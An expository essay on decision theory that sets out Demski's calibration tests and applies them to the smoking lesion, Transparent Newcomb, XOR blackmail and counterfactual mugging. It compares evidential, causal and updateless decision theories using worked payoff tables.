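G(d) = (w, u)

If chance plays a part, G(d) is a probability distribution over such pairs. Let P_d be the probabilities that G(d) assigns to the worlds. The function can depend on the choices the rule would make but not on its code, so it can't give better outcomes to people who choose alphabetically than to people who would make the same choices for better reasons.

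The notion we need depends on what we want from a decision theory. If we want advice, a decision-point is enough, because we can take a person's beliefs as given and say what they should do. If we are designing an agent, we want to know what will happen once we install the rule. A decision-point isn't enough for that, because it doesn't specify how the agent's acts affect the facts its beliefs are about.

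### Observation calibration and the smoking lesion

Suppose the function consults the rule only after some observation o, and the agent remembers nothing that o leaves out. Let Q_o be the probabilities the agent is given at that point. The problem is *observation-calibrated* for the rule d if, for every proposition X,

Q_o(X) = P_d(X | o) whenever P_d(o) > 0

The agent's utility estimates must be accurate in the same way. So among the worlds that result when agents follow d, the ones containing the observation must occur with the frequencies the agent expects. This condition doesn't apply to observations that never occur.

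Here is the test for a CDT agent in the smoking lesion, where the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses:

1. The function gives the agent the lesion with probability 0.5.
2. It consults the rule, supplying the beliefs Q(smoke) = 0.5 and Q(lesion | smoke) = 0.8.
3. CDT returns "smoke", with or without the lesion.
4. In the resulting worlds, P_d(smoke) = 1 and P_d(lesion | smoke) = 0.5.

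Neither belief matches, so the problem is not calibrated for CDT. We can repair it by changing the beliefs to 1 and 0.5. An agent who follows CDT still smokes, and the beliefs are now true, but smoking is no longer a sign of the lesion.

The test still applies if a critic says that the statistics describe other people, who smoke from habit. The agent's beliefs about those people may well be true, but its belief about what its *own* smoking indicates has to match the worlds in which its rule makes the choice, and half of those worlds contain the lesion whatever the rule returns. The test therefore builds in an answer to the reference-class question. That answer is right for a designer, who wants to know what happens to agents with this rule, but a critic could fairly say that Demski has assumed it.

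The function also can't represent a lesion that determines which rule a person follows, because the rule is its input, but it can represent one that interferes after the rule has returned an act. The version in which carriers slip more often than other people passes the test for EDT agents that decide to abstain.

Strict calibration creates a difficulty for EDT because an accurate agent that always abstains from smoking gives smoking a probability of zero, and Jeffrey's formula can't evaluate an act with probability zero. Demski considers three remedies. The first is to bar EDT from choosing any act with probability zero, but then someone could design a problem that forces the agent into any act by giving the others probability zero, and Demski thinks this is a real defect. The second is to assume that the agent occasionally slips, and let the rate of slipping shrink towards zero. The third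 is to require accuracy only for probabilities *conditional* on acts, and only for acts that sometimes occur.

The choice between the last two remedies can change whether an EDT agent smokes. With equally common slips, calibrated EDT agents smoke. Under the third remedy, we can tell an EDT agent that the probability of the lesion is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.5 if it abstains. It then abstains, so the 0.5 figure is accurate, and the 0.8 figure is never tested because nobody smokes. The agent passes, although it abstains only because of an unfounded belief. A CDT agent with the same beliefs fails because it smokes, which makes the 0.8 figure false.

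In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) require an agent's model of the world to give every act a positive probability, because the agent couldn't deliberate about an act with zero probability. They acknowledge that this makes the model wrong about the agent's actual policy, which is deterministic, and ask only that the model be accurate where it matters to the agent.

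The test can also rule out CDT for a problem that EDT fits. In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent that always does the same thing will nearly always find Death in the city where it thought he was less likely to be. It can be calibrated only if it randomises, fleeing with probability 0.449, the value at which Joyce's agent settles. An EDT agent stays and correctly expects that Death is very likely waiting for it.

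### Transparent Newcomb

In Transparent Newcomb, the prizes are the usual ones, with the $1,000 in a small box, but the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Whether the large box contains the million depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do *if it sees a particular thing*. Demski's predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and fills it if the agent would leave the small box behind. Another version asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. Demski's discussion moves between a full and an empty box, but the two versions reward different policies. With an infallible predictor, the winnings are:

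| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes one | Takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Unless otherwise stated, the discussion from here on uses the first version. In that version, an agent that sees an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000, because the predictor never considered what the agent would do in that case.

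For an agent whose rule takes both boxes on seeing the million, the situation "you see that the large box is full" is impossible to enter. A CDT agent in the smoking lesion can't be in the situation described either, so one might expect Demski to reject both problems. He thinks only the lesion is defective. In Transparent Newcomb, there is a mechanical procedure for any rule:

1. Consult the rule on the observation "the large box is full".
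2. Fill the large box if the rule returns "take one", and otherwise leave it empty.
3. Show the agent the boxes and consult the rule on what it actually sees.
4. Return the record and the winnings.

At step 3, the agent correctly believes what it sees. The two-boxer sees an empty box and knows that it is empty. Its beliefs about a full box can't be false in any world that results, because it never sees a full box in any of those worlds. In the lesion problem, however, the agent reaches the decision point with false beliefs.

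The procedure works because the predictor forecasts the agent's response to one specified observation. If it forecast the act itself, an agent with the policy in the last row of the table would make every forecast wrong, like the contrary agent that hears its forecast, and the function would have nothing to return. MacDermott and colleagues note that Christopher Meacham avoids this by forbidding agents to have such policies, but the prohibition is unnecessary when the forecast is about the response to one observation.

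### What EDT does in front of a full box

On the usual view, EDT takes both boxes. The agent can see the million, so its act carries no further evidence about it:

V(one box | full) = 1,000,000

V(both | full) = 1,001,000

In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) find that EDT takes one box, a result they call perhaps surprising. They represent decision problems as diagrams of random processes on which one can impose constraints. A constraint removes every case that violates it, and the remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

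Their general model explains how they could get this answer. An environment produces an observation, the agent turns the observation into an act, and a further process computes the utility. To evaluate an act, they constrain the agent's output to be that act and average the utility over the remaining cases, but they don't constrain the observation to be what the agent has seen. With a predictor that is right about the act 99% of the time, the average includes cases with a full box and cases with an empty one, so each act has the same value as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The disagreement is therefore about what EDT conditions on, not about arithmetic. Di Lavore and Román's calculation identifies the act that would be the best news to somebody who hasn't yet looked into the boxes. The better reading of EDT is the usual one, on which Jeffrey's theory conditions on everything the agent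 knows when it chooses, including what it saw in the boxes.

### When the predictor imagines the agent

At step 1 of the procedure, the predictor consults the rule on a full box that may not exist. Observation calibration permits this, since it compares the agent's beliefs only with worlds in which somebody really sees a full box. Demski's second condition is stricter. A problem is *subjective-state-calibrated* for d if, for every state s in which the function consults the rule,

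Q_s(X) = P_d(X | the function consults d in state s)

The test now counts consultations of the rule that the predictor only imagines. An agent whose rule is to take both boxes faces a full box only in the predictor's imagination. If such an agent were certain it saw a million dollars, it would therefore always be wrong, so the problem fails the test for that rule.

Demski repairs the problem by weakening the agent's belief. The agent knows that it sees what *appears* to be a full box, and has accurate probabilities for whether the box is real. If the predictor is infallible, a two-boxer that seems to see a million dollars should be certain that the predictor is imagining it. A one-boxer is consulted twice in each run, once in the predictor's imagination and once in reality, so if we count consultations equally, it should give itself a one-half chance of being real.

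With those beliefs, EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box, provided that the agent cares what the real agent wins. For EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. Two-boxing means that the predictor leaves the box empty, so it is worth only $1,000. For CDT, an imagined agent that takes one box causes the real one to win $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, while a real agent gives up $1,000:

U(one box) − U(both) = 0.5 × 999,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,000

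This is the same reasoning as in Neal's case of the agent that might be a simulation.

Under the stricter condition, the beliefs that count as accurate can change if a predictor imagines the agent and ignores the result, even though nothing in the real world does. The definition must also specify how to count a state that occurs several times in one run, a disputed question that Demski dislikes having to settle in a definition. He thinks the weaker condition, observation calibration, is probably more general, because nearly every problem that passes the stricter test can be redescribed as one that passes the weaker test, while the reverse seems to require restricting what predictors can do. He allows that the two may be equally expressive.

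### Choosing a policy

Under observation calibration, an agent that has seen a full box can have entirely accurate beliefs, take the extra $1,000, and still follow a rule that does badly on average. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is meant to prevent this. The agent doesn't ask which act is best given what it has observed. It chooses a policy π using the probabilities it had before observing anything, and then does what the policy prescribes:

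V(π) = Σ P(w | π) · u(w)

The sum is over worlds, and P is the agent's prior, its probabilities before any observation. This is Jeffrey's formula with policies in place of acts. Suppose the predictor in Transparent Newcomb correctly predicts 99% of the time what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

| Policy | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Takes one if full, both if empty | $990,010 |
| Always takes one | $990,000 |
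| Always takes both | $11,000 |
| Takes both if full, one if empty | $10,010 |

UDT selects the first policy. Di Lavore and Román's method can't, because it compares acts, so its options don't include doing different things after different observations.

MacDermott and colleagues argue that both changes are necessary. If an agent chooses among policies but has already updated on seeing the full box, every policy of taking both boxes when that box is full still looks $1,000 better. They apply the updateless idea to both EDT and CDT. In their last problem, the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a duplicate with the same source code.

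| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |

Updateless CDT takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because the agent's policy influences the forecast. It still defects against its duplicate, because changing how its own copy of the code runs has no physical effect on the other copy. So evidential and causal theories still disagree in some cases even when agents choose policies. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, and it is more practical because it needs only correlations between policies and outcomes, whereas nobody yet knows how to discover what would happen if an algorithm returned a different output. They hesitate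 to classify Dai's own theory as evidential, since it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about cases like the smoking lesion.

### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail is a harder test of EDT than the smoking lesion because an EDT agent can face it with accurate beliefs. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. In the usual version, the predictor is infallible and termites would do $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

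| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

Once the letter has arrived, EDT calculates

V(pay | letter) = −1,000

V(refuse | letter) = −1,000,000

because an agent that receives the letter and refuses must have termites. So the EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, since paying can't affect the termites. UDT refuses too, because the policy of refusing is better by $990 on average. The policy of paying only changes which households get letters.

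The agent that pays correctly believes that every letter it receives goes to a house without termites. If it sometimes refuses by mistake, and the predictor foresees these mistakes, then it refuses only when the house has termites, so its estimate of −$1,000,000 for refusing is also accurate. The argument that defends EDT in the lesion case therefore doesn't help it here.

An evidentialist has a narrower way out if the predictor foresees decisions but not slips. An agent that has decided to pay then receives letters only when it has no termites, so it loses nothing when it refuses by accident. It learns that refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth −$1,000, and starts to refuse deliberately. Letters now arrive only when it has termites, but it keeps refusing because paying would add $1,000 to the loss. Unforeseen slips led EDT agents to give up their winnings in the repeated Newcomb's problem,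 whereas here they teach the agent not to pay. But the predictor would then be wrong whenever the agent slipped, which the story rules out.

### Two versions of EDT over time

Policies matter even without predictors, because most agents act more than once. Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to an agent that alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps, where a hidden state may influence both its actions and its observations. They find one natural extension of CDT but two of EDT. In the *action* version of EDT, the agent conditions on its next act, while in the *policy* version it conditions on everything it plans to do from now on.

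They replace the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes people want to pet cats, because everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer. A two-day variant shows how the versions of EDT can differ. Half the population has the parasite, which will make its hosts ill tonight at a cost of 100. Tomorrow somebody will offer the agent a kitten, and petting it is worth 10. According to the statistics, 80% of people who pet the kitten have the parasite. Today the agent can pay 60 for insurance that would cover the whole loss, and buying it is not evidence of having the parasite.

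By tomorrow the agent will know whether it fell ill, so petting the kitten will give it no further evidence about that, and both versions will pet it. But they disagree about the insurance. The action version conditions only on buying or not buying, so it puts the chance of illness at 50%. Going without insurance costs it 50 on average, which is less than 60, so it declines. The policy version also conditions on its plan to pet the kitten, which raises the chance of illness to 80%. Going without insurance then costs 80 on average, so it buys.

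The policy version's 80% can be challenged with Demski's test. If every agent with this rule pets the kitten, half of the agents that pet it have the parasite. Given accurate figures, an agent using the policy version also puts the chance of having the parasite at 50% and declines the insurance.

Both versions calculate the value of future acts given the history so far, so neither is updateless. An agent using either version takes the extra $1,000 when it sees that the transparent box is full and has only one choice left to make. Like the policy version, UDT evaluates policies, but it does not condition on what the agent has seen.

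### Agents with mistaken beliefs

Demski's test excludes agents whose beliefs don't match the results of their own rule. Lewis thought that decision theory should advise such agents too, at least those that lack self-knowledge. Demski takes the designer's point of view and answers that nobody builds flaws into an agent on purpose. It seems unfair to him to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame the agent for getting the wrong answer.

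This is persuasive if we judge a rule by its results. A doctor who prescribes the right drug for the condition named in a false laboratory report hasn't reasoned badly, and the patient's death doesn't count against the doctor's method. But many critics of EDT say that abstaining is absurd given the agent's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. They think the decision-point alone is enough evidence to judge the rule.

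Still, unlike the doctor, an agent with the lesion statistics could discover the error by thinking, if it knows its rule and knows that the statistics are about agents with that rule. Its beliefs are therefore a poor basis for a verdict about ideal rationality, though not for a verdict about the confused people whom Lewis also wanted to advise.

Demski accepts that calibration is often unrealistic. Agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and updating by the laws of probability doesn't guarantee they will improve. He would replace calibration only with an account of how agents learn. Even an agent that can't inspect its preferences can observe what it does, and this may eventually give it the self-knowledge the tickle defence requires.

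### The missing prior

UDT needs information that a decision-point doesn't contain. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. This case is known as counterfactual mugging. The policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

so UDT pays. An agent that has seen the coin land tails gives heads a probability of zero, and both EDT and CDT tell it to keep its money. To follow UDT, it has to remember how likely heads was beforehand.

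It can do that easily with a coin. But suppose the predictor instead uses a distant digit of π and treats an even digit as heads. The agent calculates that the digit is odd. If its prior gives even and odd a probability of one half each, the agent should pay. If its prior already includes the truths of arithmetic, it gives an even digit a probability of zero, so the agent should refuse. The problem doesn't specify which prior is right, and Demski lists the choice of which mathematical truths to include in a prior as one of UDT's main difficulties.

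So UDT defines a best rule for each observation-calibrated problem, but not a single rule that is best for all of them. EDT and CDT do worse than UDT on some problems, but they need only the decision-point. Demski thinks UDT's limitation is minor for agents that come with a prior, as many theoretical models of agents do. One could also include the prior in the agent's state along with its current beliefs.

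### Whether acts and policies are different subjects

UDT and EDT may not disagree. William MacAskill has argued that a causal theorist can hold both that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma and that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. According to Demski, Daniel Herrmann similarly thinks that UDT applies EDT's standard to policies, and so addresses a different question from EDT.

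Demski first replies that the two questions become one if we judge a rule by its average result in a calibrated problem. That is true, but someone who distinguishes good acts from good policies will refuse to judge acts by that average. A person who has already received the blackmailer's letter can say she isn't choosing how to respond to letters in general.

His second reply appeals to what agents are. We recognise an animal as an agent largely because its parts and its behaviour serve common purposes, and advice that sets an agent against itself serves those purposes badly. EDT gives such advice in XOR blackmail. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would spend up to $990 to make itself unable to pay the blackmailer, but after one arrives, it would want to undo that arrangement. Demski suggests that a group of decision-points belongs to a single agent only if no change of rule would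 be better for some of them and worse for none. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses several versions of UDT to study the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

The conflict does count against EDT, but Demski's own account gives a defender a way to accept it. He grants that an agent may reasonably care only about what happens in the actual world. Such an agent can refuse the mugger after the coin lands tails, since the $10,000 would have gone to somebody in a world it doesn't care about. On his proposal, how the coin landed is then part of the agent's uncertainty about what is worth caring about. The agent should update on everything it sees if every fact is part of that uncertainty, and should choose one policy and keep to it if no fact is. He says he hasn't worked out the proposal in detail. As it stands, whether to update depends on the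 agent's values, so anyone who faults EDT for updating must first say what its agent cares about.

### Situations that a rule prevents

Nate Soares has proposed that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. Transparent Newcomb illustrates this in the version where the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing that box empty. Leaving the $1,000 after seeing an empty large box would earn the agent nothing. But if the predictor is infallible, an agent that would do so never sees an empty large box. It sees a full one and can take $1,001,000.

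The idea explains why it can be a mistake to judge a rule by its worst-looking answer, but it applies only to situations that depend on the rule. In XOR blackmail, refusing to pay rules out getting the letter without having termites, but it can't rule out termites. And if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, an agent that always leaves the $1,000 will face an empty box in about one game in a hundred and go home with nothing. Its policy still does much better on average, earning $990,000 against $11,000 for always taking both. But the policy is now justified only by its average payoff, since the empty box is rare rather than impossible, and a causal theorist will ask why an agent that is actually facing the empty box should leave the $1,000.

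Demski extends Soares's idea to problems that aren't calibrated for a rule. If we can't put the rule into the problem as described, we can't criticize what it would do there, so he thinks a failure to fit is usually a good sign. For example, the CDT agent in the Cosmic Ray problem ends up richer by acting contrary to what it was told about itself.

But Demski adds that such a failure is not always a merit. If an agent is told that it will certainly take $100 rather than $1, but its rule is to take the smaller sum, it also makes the statement false, and it earns only $1. The smoking lesion is a less artificial example. Neither EDT nor CDT fits the original statistics, yet the EDT agents end up 10 worse off on average than the CDT agents. It may be unfair to blame the EDT agents for acting on false figures, but they gained nothing by making the figures false. To compare the two rules fairly,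 Demski would use only problems that are calibrated for both.
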